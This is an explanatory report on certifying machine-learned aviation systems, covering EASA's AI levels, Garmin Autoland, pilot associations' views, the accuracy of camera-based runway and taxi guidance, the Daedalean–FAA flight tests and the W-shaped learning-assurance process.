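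The readback matters because pilots can only correct a radio message, not override it, once it has gone out. If the software mishears an instruction to stop before a runway, the controller may catch the error in the readback, and the crew may catch it when confirming the route. These are good protections, but they depend on people listening to a routine exchange that they no longer conduct themselves.

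The levels have a different weakness when advice is urgent. Software might spot a vehicle on the runway and tell the pilot to climb away with five seconds left to act. This is Level 1B because the pilot moves the controls, but five seconds is hardly enough to find the vehicle, judge whether it is in the way and weigh the alternatives. Airliners already carry collision-avoidance equipment that works similarly. It tells the crew to climb or descend, and pilots train to respond within about five seconds without first looking for the other aircraft.

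EASA's levels contain no time limit, so this advice gets the same level as a suggestion that the pilot can consider for ten minutes. Its safety depends largely on what happens when the pilot follows wrong advice. An unnecessary climb usually wastes fuel and time, but unfounded advice to continue could lead to a collision. A designer could reduce the risk by allowing the software to recommend only the climb. The level would still be 1B, but the hazard assessment would include the lower risk.

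### Garmin Autoland and the three scales

Garmin Autoland can choose an airport, fly there and land with no action from a pilot. It made its first emergency landing in service on 20 December 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop. The aircraft was flying without passengers from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver when the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The two pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) confirms that neither pilot was incapacitated. The FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

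King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes the pilots' decision as conscious. The landing is good evidence that the system works outside tests, but Autoland is best justified by a different emergency, in which the only pilot collapses and a passenger is left alone. One success is also very little evidence of how often the system would fail.

Autoland has no EASA AI level because it is conventional automation. If Garmin rebuilt it around a trained neural network, the closest match would be Level 3B, since it can complete a landing with nobody on board able to supervise it. Two alert pilots in the cockpit over Colorado would not have lowered that level, because it reflects the most a system can do.

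Autonomy, the use of learning and the severity of failure are therefore three separate scales. A system can be high on one and low on the others:

| System | Who acts | Trained network? | Worst plausible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude display in cloud | Pilot | No | Catastrophic |
| Collins's cruise altitude advice | Pilot | Yes | Minor |
| Camera-based runway guidance on a display | Pilot | Yes | Up to hazardous |
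| The same guidance fed to an autopilot | System, under supervision | Yes | Possibly catastrophic |
| Conventional autoland in fog | System, under supervision | No | Catastrophic |
| Garmin Autoland with no pilot able to fly | System | No | Catastrophic |

The display in the third row is only Level 1A, the lowest level of pilot assistance, but EASA assumes in its discussion that it could contribute to a hazardous failure. On a large aeroplane, a failure of that severity would normally require assurance level B, where EASA will not at first accept machine-learned components. Such a display could therefore be impossible to approve for now, although the FAA has approved Garmin Autoland, which needs no pilot.

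Autoland also has a much lower standard to meet than a system for everyday landings. It is meant for an aircraft that nobody on board can fly, where the alternative is probably a crash, while an everyday system has to compare well with two healthy pilots and an ILS.

### What pilots and manufacturers want

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, want a stricter limit than EASA's. Their joint position of December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, calls for AI that presents options and never a fixed outcome. The system should show how it arrived at the options and its confidence level for each. The pilot should choose one, or none, and start any action that follows. Pilots should also be able to override any automation that uses an AI output.

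This position would rule out Level 3 and most of what distinguishes Level 2B. It could allow a taxi system that waits for the crew to approve its route, though perhaps not one that decides by itself to steer around an obstacle. The demand for options makes sense for diversions, where the best airport depends on fuel, weather and a sick passenger's condition. It makes less sense for perception, because a runway is in one place and a display showing three possible positions would be worse than one showing a single position with an accurate margin of error.

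ECA and IFALPA also consider "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions. Read literally, this would exclude almost every neural network, because engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. A more workable reading would require evidence about when the network fails and a record of what the crew saw. The associations do ask for such a record, to keep the system transparent and help improve it.

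The pilot associations' argument about liability is stronger. If a pilot shares decisions with an AI system, it may be unclear who is responsible for the result, and the pilot might follow bad advice because rejecting it would be harder to defend afterwards. The associations want AI's authority and liability to remain consistent with those of any other aircraft system. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* bases the pilot's final say on existing international and European rules, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a warning about automation that sidelines pilots. The liability problem is real even though pilots also have an interest in keeping their jobs.

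*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports an EASA survey that asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, including one that supports pilots in go-arounds, when an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. Two thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight, for reasons that included doubts about performance, unclear accountability and the need for human control. On average, respondents had no firm opinion on whether they would be comfortable with, trust or accept any of the uses, but they strongly favoured regulating all eight.

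The two-thirds figure is a poor guide to opinion on cockpit AI. The other scenarios included monitoring workers' bodies and assigning airlines to terminals, so a person who objected only to body monitoring counts the same as one who objected to everything.

Manufacturers argue that more automation would make flying safer and reduce crews' workload. Boeing expects automatic taxiing to make crews more aware of their surroundings and of what the controller has cleared them to do. One pilot could monitor the system instead of steering, and controllers would no longer need to guide an equipped aircraft turn by turn. These benefits are plausible at a large, unfamiliar airport at night, but they are predictions about an experimental system, and EASA's account of the project includes no measurements to support them. The claim about workload depends on monitoring being easier than steering, and research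 on how well pilots catch automation errors gives reason for caution.

### Can nominal oversight disguise autonomy?

EASA's definitions leave some room for a manufacturer to take an autonomous system, add a pilot and a disconnect button, and call the result Level 2, because they describe what the pilot is able to do. During automatic taxiing, for example, the system might fail to detect a truck and show the pilot a clear path. The pilot can press the button at any moment but may see no reason to.

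In its September 2026 paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For that role to be realistic when the system gives a misleading output, the pilot needs a cue from a source other than the faulty system and enough time to act on it.

Whether the taxiing example passes this test depends on the conditions. In daylight, a pilot looking out of the window can see the truck and brake. At 30 knots, the maximum taxi speed in Boeing's example, the aircraft travels about 75 metres during five seconds of inattention. In thick fog, the pilot may have no independent view of the truck at all. The system is Level 2A in both cases, even though the pilot's supervision in fog is largely nominal.

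The objection is therefore right about the levels, but a manufacturer gains less than it seems from understating a system's level. A lower level does not by itself make a failure less severe. If the crew could not realistically detect the error, the hazard assessment should give no credit for their presence. Engineers who analysed a runway alignment function rated its failure as catastrophic with or without a supervising human. A misleadingly low level helps the manufacturer only if the safety assessment also overestimates what the pilot can do.

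Accountability is harder to assign this way. EASA's Level 2 keeps the pilot accountable in fog as well as in daylight. ECA and IFALPA hold that people should answer for outcomes only if they have matching control and understanding, and the FAA's principle would move responsibility to the designer along with the task. Both ideas would be fairer to the pilot in fog, but someone would have to decide, for each function and set of conditions, whether the pilot could really have intervened.

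According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about EASA's Level 3 draft, the agency is also considering "delegated oversight", in which a separate system replaces the human monitor. A manufacturer using that approach could no longer rely on a pilot as the safeguard and would have to show that the monitoring system works.

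## How do camera-based aids for landing and taxiing work, and how accurate must they be?

A pilot or automatic monitor supervising a landing aid has to distinguish ordinary measurement error from a fault. With a camera, the ordinary error shrinks as the aircraft gets closer to the runway. A one-pixel error in measuring the runway's width in the image can make the estimated distance wrong by tens of metres early in an approach, but only a few metres near the end. The acceptable error depends on whether a pilot glances at the output in good weather or an autopilot follows it to the ground.

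### Why use a camera?

An instrument landing system (ILS) serves only runways that have the right antennas. AIN (2019), reporting on the camera-assisted automatic landing of a Diamond DA42 light twin-engine aircraft, noted that airliner autoland works at a limited number of runways, while vision can help at any runway the aircraft can use. Airbus had the same aim when it fitted a test airliner with cameras and other sensors for its ATTOL project. Acubed, an Airbus research unit that worked on the project, argues in *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* that aircraft can land themselves almost anywhere only if they don't need navigation equipment at every airport.

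Satellite navigation also works without antennas at each runway, but its signals are weak and come from outside the aircraft. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, list jamming, false signals and outages among its risks. Their report covers a year of joint research by Daedalean and the FAA, done in part to find out whether a camera could serve as a backup when GPS fails. Jamming does not affect a camera, so the two are unlikely to fail together, but they are not completely independent. In the flight tests, Daedalean's system used GPS to help select the runway before the approach, and one of its planned safety checks needs a rough position from another source.

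An ordinary camera needs a clear view of the runway, just as a pilot does, so it cannot replace an ILS in fog. Daedalean's system requires at least 4 kilometres of visibility. Camera-based help could still be valuable in clear weather. Balduzzi and colleagues cite European figures showing that 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happened during landing, and an older American review in which more than 90% of accidents happened in good visibility.

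### From image to guidance

Daedalean's camera takes a 12-megapixel image six times a second. A neural network searches each image for runways and draws a box around each one it finds. Conventional software then links the boxes from image to image and accepts a runway only after several detections in a row. This screens out brief false alarms but adds a delay. If the network misses a visible runway in 5% of images and the software requires five consecutive detections, the average delay is about one second.

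The system also has to pick the right runway. The pipeline in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) keeps the candidate with the highest confidence score. That works if there is only one runway, but with parallel runways the score does not show which one the controller has assigned. Daedalean leaves the choice to the pilot or the flight plan.

Next, the software crops the image to the area around the runway and passes it to a second network, which locates the runway's corners or edges. Many designs use the four corners. Their coordinates give eight numbers, while a pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. The two extra numbers help the software detect errors. If a tree hides one corner, only six numbers remain, which leaves none for this check. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) describes how designs that rely on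 corners alone can fail on final approach, when corners leave the picture or something blocks them. Its network detects the runway's lines instead, but the work did not test whether this makes the pose more accurate.

Daedalean had similar doubts about corners, and its second network estimates six quantities that describe the runway's outline, including the angle between its two sides and the "vanishing point", where the sides would meet if extended into the distance. The software can work these out even when trees hide the corners.

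Ordinary geometry code turns the outline into a pose. For corners, the code usually starts from a trial pose, calculates where the four corners would appear in the image, and adjusts the pose until they are as close as possible to where the network found them. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) gives less weight to corners whose location is uncertain, and calculates how uncertain the resulting pose is. With Daedalean's six quantities, the code can instead calculate the pose directly from a formula. Both methods need a known runway dimension, because a small runway nearby can look exactly like a large one further away. Daedalean takes the runway's width from a database.

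A filter then combines the latest pose with earlier ones and with a simple model of how an aircraft descends. This smooths out jumps and keeps the guidance available during short gaps. The system then calculates how far the aircraft is from the desired path, sideways and vertically, and sends the result to a display or an autopilot.

### How a pixel becomes 67 metres

A simple camera model shows how accurate such a system can be. If a runway of width W is at distance R, its near end appears in the image with a width of

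w = fW/R,

where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, an object one metre wide covers one pixel at 3,000 metres. The rate at which the width changes with distance is

dw/dR = −fW/R²,

so an error of one pixel in the width shifts the calculated distance by about

R²/(fW).

The error grows with the square of the distance. The table illustrates this for a runway 45 metres wide and a focal length of 3,000 pixels. The last column shows a different error, from misjudging the runway's direction by 0.1°. The figures in the table are not measurements of a real system.

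| Distance | Width in the image | Distance error from one pixel | Sideways error from 0.1° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 45 pixels | 67 m | 5.2 m |
| 1,500 m | 90 pixels | 17 m | 2.6 m |
| 600 m | 225 pixels | 2.7 m | 1.0 m |

The sideways error arises because a runway can appear left of centre for two reasons: the aircraft is to the right of it, or the nose points to the right. To separate the two, the software has to know the aircraft's heading relative to the runway. An error of 0.1° in that heading, at 3,000 metres, gives

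3,000 m × tan 0.1° ≈ 5 m.

The vanishing point helps because its place in the image depends only on where the camera points, not on where the aircraft is. In this example, 0.1° corresponds to about five pixels.

A real system may gain less accuracy near the runway than the table suggests. Daedalean enlarges the box around the runway to three times its size and then resizes it to 128 by 128 pixels. If each side triples, the runway spans about 43 pixels of the crop at any distance. One pixel of error in the crop then changes the estimated distance by about 2%, or 14 metres at 600 metres. Networks can locate an edge to a fraction of a pixel, so the actual error may be smaller.

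An error in the database has a similar effect. If the database gives the runway width as 46 metres instead of 45, every calculated distance is 2.2% too long, which adds another 67 metres at 3,000 metres. The calculated height is too large by the same percentage, so the angle of descent, which depends on the ratio of height to distance, is still correct.

The filter cannot remove an error of this kind, since it is the same in every image. It may also reduce random errors less than expected, because the network's errors in successive images are correlated. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the correlation lasted about three seconds, or 18 images. Daedalean's camera provides 60 measurements in ten seconds, and averaging them would reduce a random error nearly eightfold if they were independent. With the correlation, they are equivalent to only about three independent measurements, and a plain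 average reduces the error by a little less than half. Daedalean's filter also uses a model of the aircraft's motion, and it removed most of the noise in simulation. But the simulation treated the errors in successive images as independent, so it probably overstated how well the filter works.

### What the rules demand of automatic landing

The European rules for automatic landing, in EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*, limit where the wheels may touch the runway. The aircraft should land between 60 and 823 metres past the threshold, which is the start of the runway. On a runway 45 metres wide, the outer wheels must also stay within 21 metres of the centreline, which leaves them at least 1.5 metres from the edge. The accepted probability of landing outside these limits is about one in a million when wind, weight and other conditions vary as expected. It is about one in 100,000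 when one of those conditions is at its worst, and the limit for late touchdowns is then 914 metres.

To see what this means for guidance, take an airliner whose outer wheels are 12 metres apart. Its centre can be 15 metres off the centreline before a wheel exceeds the limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an error that occurs once in a million landings is about 4.9 standard deviations from the average, so the standard deviation may be at most

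15 m ÷ 4.9 ≈ 3 m.

The camera can account for only part of the total allowed error, because gusts and the rest of the landing system also add error. In EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability*, the automatic landing system includes every sensor, computer and actuator that takes the aircraft to touchdown.

Older requirements call for similar accuracy. *737 Autoland navigation*, a paper on satellite-guided landings, gives the accuracy standard for the lowest visibility as 13 feet (4 metres) sideways and 2 feet (0.6 metres) vertically at the threshold, in 95% of cases. The standard also allows no more than one undetected guidance failure in two billion approaches. Limits along the runway are looser. The FAA's *AC 20-57A* (1971) allowed a spread of 1,500 feet (460 metres) for about 95% of touchdowns.

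By these standards, a sideways error of one metre at 600 metres is good. The geometry does not rule out landing by camera, at least in clear weather. It is harder to show that large errors are rare enough. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that locate points on objects in everyday photographs and found that large errors were more frequent than a normal distribution predicts. If the same is true for images of runways, a system with a standard deviation of 3 metres would exceed the limit more often than once in a million landings, and a few hundred good approaches would not reveal the problem.

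The American criteria are written for sources of guidance other than cameras. The FAA long published them in *AC 120-28D* (1999). Its successor, *AC 20-191*, tailors the requirements for approach and landing to the ILS and to GBAS, a form of satellite guidance corrected by a ground station at the airport. A manufacturer that wanted to land an airliner by camera would have to agree with the FAA on how to adapt these requirements.

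A camera system that only advises the pilot can reasonably meet a lower standard, because it does not control the touchdown. Daedalean's guidance is meant to end 0.3 nautical miles (560 metres) before the runway, and the pilot, who has had the runway in view throughout, then lands by eye. For this use, Balduzzi and colleagues rate undetected wrong guidance as a major failure, which leads to assurance level C. If the system steers an aircraft with no human involved, they rate the same failure as catastrophic and assign level A.

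Advice must also refer to the right runway. A pose estimate accurate to a metre is still misleading if it is relative to a runway parallel to the one the pilot is cleared to land on.

### The FAA and Daedalean flight tests

Daedalean demonstrated its system on 31 March 2021 at airports on Florida's Atlantic coast. The camera was under the right wing of a Cessna 182, a single-engine light aircraft. A computer in the cabin processed the images and sent the results to a tablet and an Avidyne cockpit display. Two FAA staff were invited on board to note when the system found the runway, whether the runway outline was correct and whether the guidance seemed reasonable.

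The system was designed to give guidance between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres and 560 metres) from a paved runway with visible markings, in daylight, with the sun at least 5° above the horizon. The descent angle had to be between 2.5° and 8°. The tests deliberately went beyond some of these limits and also included runways that were not in the training data. The network did not keep learning during the flights.

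| Runway | Approaches in training data | Test conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | Clear day | Good guidance, with brief losses of the runway in sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | Clear day | Good on two approaches; no guidance on two others, where a parallel runway confused the system |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | Low sun and glare | Good angles, but distance and height slightly too small |
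| Sebastian 23 | 2 | Around sunset | Guidance began later as the light faded |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | Day, then near darkness | Good on a steep 8° approach by day; no guidance in the dark |

On the first approach, guidance began 1.9 nautical miles (3.5 kilometres) out and mostly stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track. Balduzzi and colleagues measured sideways deviation angles from a point 2,000 metres beyond the threshold and vertical angles from a point 1,000 metres beyond it, so 0.3° amounts to about 13 metres sideways and 8 metres vertically at the end of the guided stretch. That accuracy is useful to a pilot who can see the runway, but much too coarse for an automatic landing. The GPS track had an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, so this test could not have demonstrated an accuracy of 0.6 metres even with a perfect camera system.

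Most of the failures had clear causes. The test computer could search the full image for runways only every 1.4 seconds, so the system lost track of the runway when the aircraft turned sharply. At Vero Beach, the database had a slightly wrong width for one runway, which caused the distance and height errors that the camera formula predicts. During cruise between airports, the system briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway.

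The evening results are less clear. Balduzzi and colleagues say the system gave useful guidance on the last approach to Sebastian, when the runway was barely visible in the images. The FAA pilots reported that in evening conditions it failed to detect a runway they could see. This is partly because the camera had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than what the pilots saw.

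The most important failures appear only in the appendix. On one approach of the second flight, the system locked on to something outside the runway and displayed wrong guidance, and a similar failure followed two approaches later. Daedalean had switched off the check for images unlike the training data (out-of-distribution inputs) because it was unfinished. The company says its later version easily recognises the situation and gives no guidance, which is plausible, but the flights did not test it. Two such failures in a reported total of eighteen approaches are too few to estimate a rate, particularly for a prototype without its monitor, but they show that misleading output was a practical problem.

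The report's summary says the system performed well and its failures were well understood. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), which reproduces the company's press release, highlights a runway outside the training data that the system spotted from almost 5 kilometres away. Spotting a runway is only the first step, and the release does not mention the wrong guidance or the runways the system missed. Daedalean's staff wrote the report, and the FAA published it with a note that it does not represent FAA policy.

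Tests on recorded images also showed that the network was less accurate on unfamiliar runways. Partway through training, its typical error in locating the threshold was about 17 pixels on runways it had never seen, compared with 1 to 6 pixels on new approaches to three familiar airfields. In the worst 5% of cases on unfamiliar runways, the error exceeded 300 pixels. The network also misjudged the angle between the runway's sides more often on those runways, and the calculated height is especially sensitive to that angle at long range. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some features of its training runways and needed more varied data or a simpler design. The good approaches at Vero Beach are encouraging, but they covered only two runways at one airport, so they don't show whether the system works at thousands of others.

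The project also tried the W-shaped process, a method for developing trained components. Because the design was still changing, Daedalean used its validation images for the final test instead of collecting a separate set.

### What the LARD images can and cannot show

Few research groups can fly hundreds of approaches to collect images, so *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides an open dataset for runway detection. Most of its images are synthetic views from Google Earth. The software that produces them calculates where each runway corner should be, so nobody has to mark the corners. The dataset also includes some frames from real landing videos, which people labelled by hand.

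Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, expanded the LARD dataset to about 110,000 synthetic images of 260 busy airports. They used three sources of satellite imagery and two flight simulators, and kept half the airports for testing. They also had to correct the runway positions, because the open database they started from was typically wrong by a few metres, enough to make a label useless. A certified database should be better, but the wrong width at Vero Beach shows that errors occur in practice.

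All the images show good weather. Satellite imagery cannot reproduce clouds or rain and shows night scenes poorly. The two flight simulators can reproduce all of these, but Bougacha and colleagues left these conditions out to keep the five sources comparable. They also excluded runways without the usual threshold stripes and images with badly degraded or missing markings. The imagery caused those defects, but real runways can have worn markings too. The images are separate stills, so they cannot be used to measure how errors persist over time or how well a filter handles them.

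The best reported detection score is 0.967 out of 1, achieved on runways within the intended conditions by a detector from YOLO, a widely used family of object-detection networks. The score reflects both missed runways and false detections. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. A box of the right size could therefore be off to one side by a third of its width and still pass, which is 15 metres for a 45-metre runway seen from straight ahead. When the required overlap rises to three quarters, the score falls to 0.812.

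The resolution of the images also limits how accurately position can be calculated from them. They are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°, equivalent to a focal length of about 890 pixels. A 45-metre-wide runway seen from 6,000 metres is less than 7 pixels wide. At 3,000 metres, a one-pixel error changes the calculated distance by about 225 metres, more than three times as much as in the earlier example.

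Bougacha and colleagues also trained detectors on one image source at a time. The detector trained only on the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other sources, while training on all five sources gave the best average result. A network can apparently learn the look of a simulator as well as that of a runway, so a good score on synthetic images is weak evidence of performance with a real camera. *LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025), a presentation on the same project, includes a trial on a cockpit video of a landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the dataset. The trial is a useful demonstration, but it covers only one landing, in sunny weather.

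Other recent work has improved the later steps. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network that locates runway features more accurately than the designs it was compared with. It also estimates its own error to within a fraction of a pixel, so that software can reject faulty outputs in flight. Klushyn and colleagues, several of whom work for Airbus, add an error estimate for each corner to a network that has already been trained. Each estimate is an ellipse around the corner, and the pose calculation can give less weight to corners with large ellipses. The original network and its predictions stay unchanged, so a manufacturer might not have to repeat all its earlier tests. LARD 2.0 scores only the first step, so it cannot show which of these methods gives the most accurate pose.

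### Following a line on the ground

Taxiing needs less geometry. To follow a taxiway's painted centreline, a system mainly needs the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to one side of the line, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft and the line. A network can estimate both directly from camera images. A simple controller then steers the nosewheel by an amount

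steering angle = −(a × cross-track error + b × heading error),

where engineers choose a and b to suit the aircraft and its speed. The second term is needed because an aircraft that steered by distance alone would reach the line while still pointing across it, and would overshoot.

Pixel errors matter far less during taxiing than on an approach. With a focal length of 3,000 pixels, one pixel corresponds to less than a centimetre on the ground 20 metres ahead. The greater danger is following the wrong line, for example at a junction or where old markings show through new paint. The network could then output a cross-track error of zero while the aircraft rolls towards a runway it has no clearance to enter.

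Even with the right line, the system has to allow for the size of the aircraft. Suppose that a taxiway is 23 metres wide and an airliner's outer wheels are 11 metres apart, which leaves 6 metres on each side. On a long curve with a radius of 50 metres, an aircraft with 25 metres between its nosewheel and main wheels cuts the corner by

50 − √(50² − 25²) ≈ 7 m.

A long aircraft's main wheels could leave the pavement in a curve even if the nosewheel is exactly on the line. Airports widen many curves for this reason, and pilots of long aircraft steer the nosewheel past the line before turning. An automatic system would need to do the same.

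Boeing's automatic taxiing project with EASA, the Level 2A example, also involves detecting obstacles, which is harder. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots needs about 75 metres to stop if the system takes one second to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At that distance, a truck 2.5 metres wide would span about 100 pixels in the example camera's image, so it should be easy to see in daylight. A thin tow bar or a person crouching beside a wheel would be much harder to detect.

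Lidar suits this task because it works in the dark and measures distance directly, while a single camera has to infer distance from an object's size or from where the object meets the ground. Boeing's plan to add cameras to the lidar is sensible because a camera is better at showing what an object is. This helps determine whether the aircraft should wait for a truck to move on or go around one that is parked.

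Unlike a landing aircraft, a taxiing aircraft can usually stop when the system's output is uncertain. But stopping may be unsafe on or near an active runway, where the aircraft may be in the path of one that is landing.

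## How is a machine-learned component developed so that it can be approved?

A rule that stops a taxiing aircraft when its camera system's output is uncertain takes a few lines of code, and developers can trace each line to a requirement, as DO-178C expects. But the neural network that detects a truck in the aircraft's path may contain millions of weights, none of which can be traced to a requirement, so its developers need another way to show that training has produced the right behaviour.

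### Why the software standard does not fit

The mismatch starts with the requirements, because developers cannot break "recognise a runway" down into detailed requirements as they would a rule for removing a steering cue. A runway is a long paved strip with white markings, but some roads also fit that description. Further rules about shape and colour would need exceptions for shadows, tyre marks, faded paint and trees that hide a corner, all expressed in pixel brightness. Programmers can write such functions by hand, but Balduzzi and colleagues consider the results far less accurate than a landing system needs. The network instead learns what counts as a runway from training images, so those images partly serve as a specification.

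The standard's measure of test coverage also loses its value for a neural network. Coverage is meant to reveal code that no test has run. In a network, nearly the same multiplications and additions run for every image, whether or not it shows a runway, so a single test can produce 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) describes these problems. It is a joint industry review by SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics. EASA addresses the problems with what it calls learning assurance, the activities that give confidence in a component developed by training on data. Learning assurance adds to DO-178C, which still applies to the code that runs the network and the ordinary code around it.

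### The W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean worked out the main steps in two joint projects between 2019 and 2021. The first produced *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN, 2020), which used a visual landing system as its example. EASA called it a first major step in defining learning assurance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the second project, which dealt with moving a trained network to flight hardware and used traffic detection as its example.

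Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. The process for machine-learned components looks like a W, with a middle peak where engineers verify the trained network before converting it for the aircraft.

| Step | Evidence | Errors it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Reviewed requirements, including the operating conditions | Missing or ambiguous conditions |
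| Data management | Traceable, labelled images and an analysis of what they cover | Wrong labels, gaps in the data |
| Planning of the training | Accuracy targets, candidate designs and settings | Targets changed to suit the results |
| Training | Records that allow others to repeat each run | Memorised images, results that depend on luck |
| Verification of the trained model | Results on unseen images, analysis of failures | Poor generalisation, systematic errors |
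| Conversion to flight hardware | A record of every change to the model | Unintended changes in behaviour |
| Renewed verification | Accuracy, timing and memory use on that hardware | Accuracy lost in conversion, late outputs |
| Independent check of data and learning | An audit of how the team used its data | Test images used in development |
| Integration and final verification | Tests of the whole system against its requirements | Faults in how the network and other parts work together |

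Generalisation is how well a trained model performs on unseen inputs from its intended conditions. The team can go back a step, for example to collect more images after a poor result, but it has to assess whether this weakens the later evidence. EASA also expects a plan that describes the whole process and how it connects with conventional development.

### Turning operating conditions into data requirements

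For its landing system, Daedalean separated software requirements from network requirements. One software requirement is that the network must run in under 5 milliseconds, and developers can handle this under DO-178C. The network requirements determine which images the team must collect.

Those requirements depend on the operational design domain (ODD). EASA first asks for the operating conditions of the whole system, in terms a pilot would use, such as distance, weather and time of day. The ODD then refines these conditions for the machine-learned component and adds properties of its input, such as brightness, contrast and blur from a vibrating camera. The ODD's ranges can be narrower than those of the whole system, to exclude conditions in which the network performs poorly. Occasionally they are wider, so that the network trains on conditions just beyond those it will operate in.

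The table below lists the limits of Daedalean's system, as described by Balduzzi and colleagues. The last two columns illustrate what each limit implies for the data and what could still go wrong.

| Condition | Limit | Images needed | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway width | Must be in the database | Narrow and wide runways | The database entry is wrong |
| Runway slope | Must be in the database | Uphill, downhill and level runways | A hump that one average slope cannot describe |
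| Light | Daytime, sun more than 5° above the horizon, image brightness 30 to 140 | High and low sun from every direction | One half in deep shadow, with normal average brightness |
| Rain | Visibility of at least 4 km | Wet runways and light rain | A drop on the lens |
| Snow | Markings clearly visible | Cleared runways in snowy surroundings | Snow along one edge makes the runway look narrower |
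| Distance | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles | The full range at every permitted angle | Distant images that all show shallow approaches |
| Camera condition | Sharpness above 4.5, contrast 25 to 95 | Slight blur, haze and dirt | Dirt hides one corner of an otherwise sharp image |

Several of these gaps would produce misleading output. If snow makes a 45-metre runway look 40 metres wide, the system overestimates the distance by 12.5%, so a runway 1,500 metres away appears to be almost 1,700 metres away. The image could still be within every limit on brightness, sharpness and contrast.

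Limits can also conflict. Daedalean's system is meant to work down to 0.3 nautical miles (560 metres) from the runway, on paths as shallow as 2.5°, and at heights above 100 feet (30 metres). Over level ground, an aircraft on the shallowest path falls below 100 feet about 650 metres from the runway. For about the next 90 metres, it meets the distance limit but not the height limit, so the requirements must specify whether guidance should continue. EASA wants experts to review both the ranges and how they depend on each other.

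Two projects can also mean different conditions by "landing". The ODD that Bougacha and colleagues chose for LARD 2.0 covers distances of 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway and vertical angles of 1.8° to 5.2°, so its images cannot be used to test a network on the 8° approach that Daedalean's system allows. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) restricts its runway detector to cases where the aircraft is in the approach path of only one runway. This avoids the confusion between parallel runways that Daedalean encountered at Vero Beach, but a product could rely on such a limit only if the pilot or another system enforced it.

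To find gaps, EASA suggests dividing the range of each condition into bands and counting the images in every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten conditions with five bands each give

5¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 million combinations.

Daedalean's 200,000 or so real images could cover at most about 2% of these combinations. Developers have to decide which ones matter, and EASA accepts that this takes extensive expert judgement but says little about how to draw up an ODD. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a step-by-step method that records each condition in a table and traces it from the whole system to the component. They tried it on a collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed ODD than earlier work had, though the table still leaves out any condition that nobody thought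 of.

### How a closed runway or displaced threshold escapes

Daedalean's operating limits require the system not to mistake a closed runway for an open one. Airports usually mark closed runways with large crosses, but the edges, the surface and often the old markings remain. The operating parameters Daedalean published for planning its data include the runway's size and type, its surroundings and the presence of parallel runways, but not whether the runway is open.

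A team could therefore cover every parameter with images of open runways alone. The network would learn to recognise a runway by its two long edges and some white paint, but not to check for the crosses that mark a closed one. Test images from the same flights would not reveal the problem, because they too would show only open runways. To fix this, the team can collect or simulate images of closed runways and label them as places where the system must not offer guidance. This would not help with a runway that closed an hour ago and has no crosses yet, so the system or the pilot also needs current information from the airport.

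Balduzzi and colleagues define the threshold as the end of the runway closest to the aircraft. Some runways, however, begin with pavement that aircraft may use for taxiing or take-off but not for landing, often because trees or buildings stand close to that end. Arrows on this pavement lead to a painted bar, called the displaced threshold, where the landing area starts. On such a runway, one person could take the definition to mean the painted bar and another the start of the pavement.

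Suppose that the labellers mark the start of the pavement and the real threshold is 300 metres further on. On a 3° approach, the guidance would then put the aircraft too low by

300 m × tan 3° ≈ 16 m,

possibly over the very trees that caused the displacement. The network could score perfectly in testing, because the test labels would contain the same mistake. A pilot or airport specialist reviewing the requirements might see the ambiguity at once. Comparing the labels with surveyed threshold positions would also expose it.

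### Collecting and labelling the images

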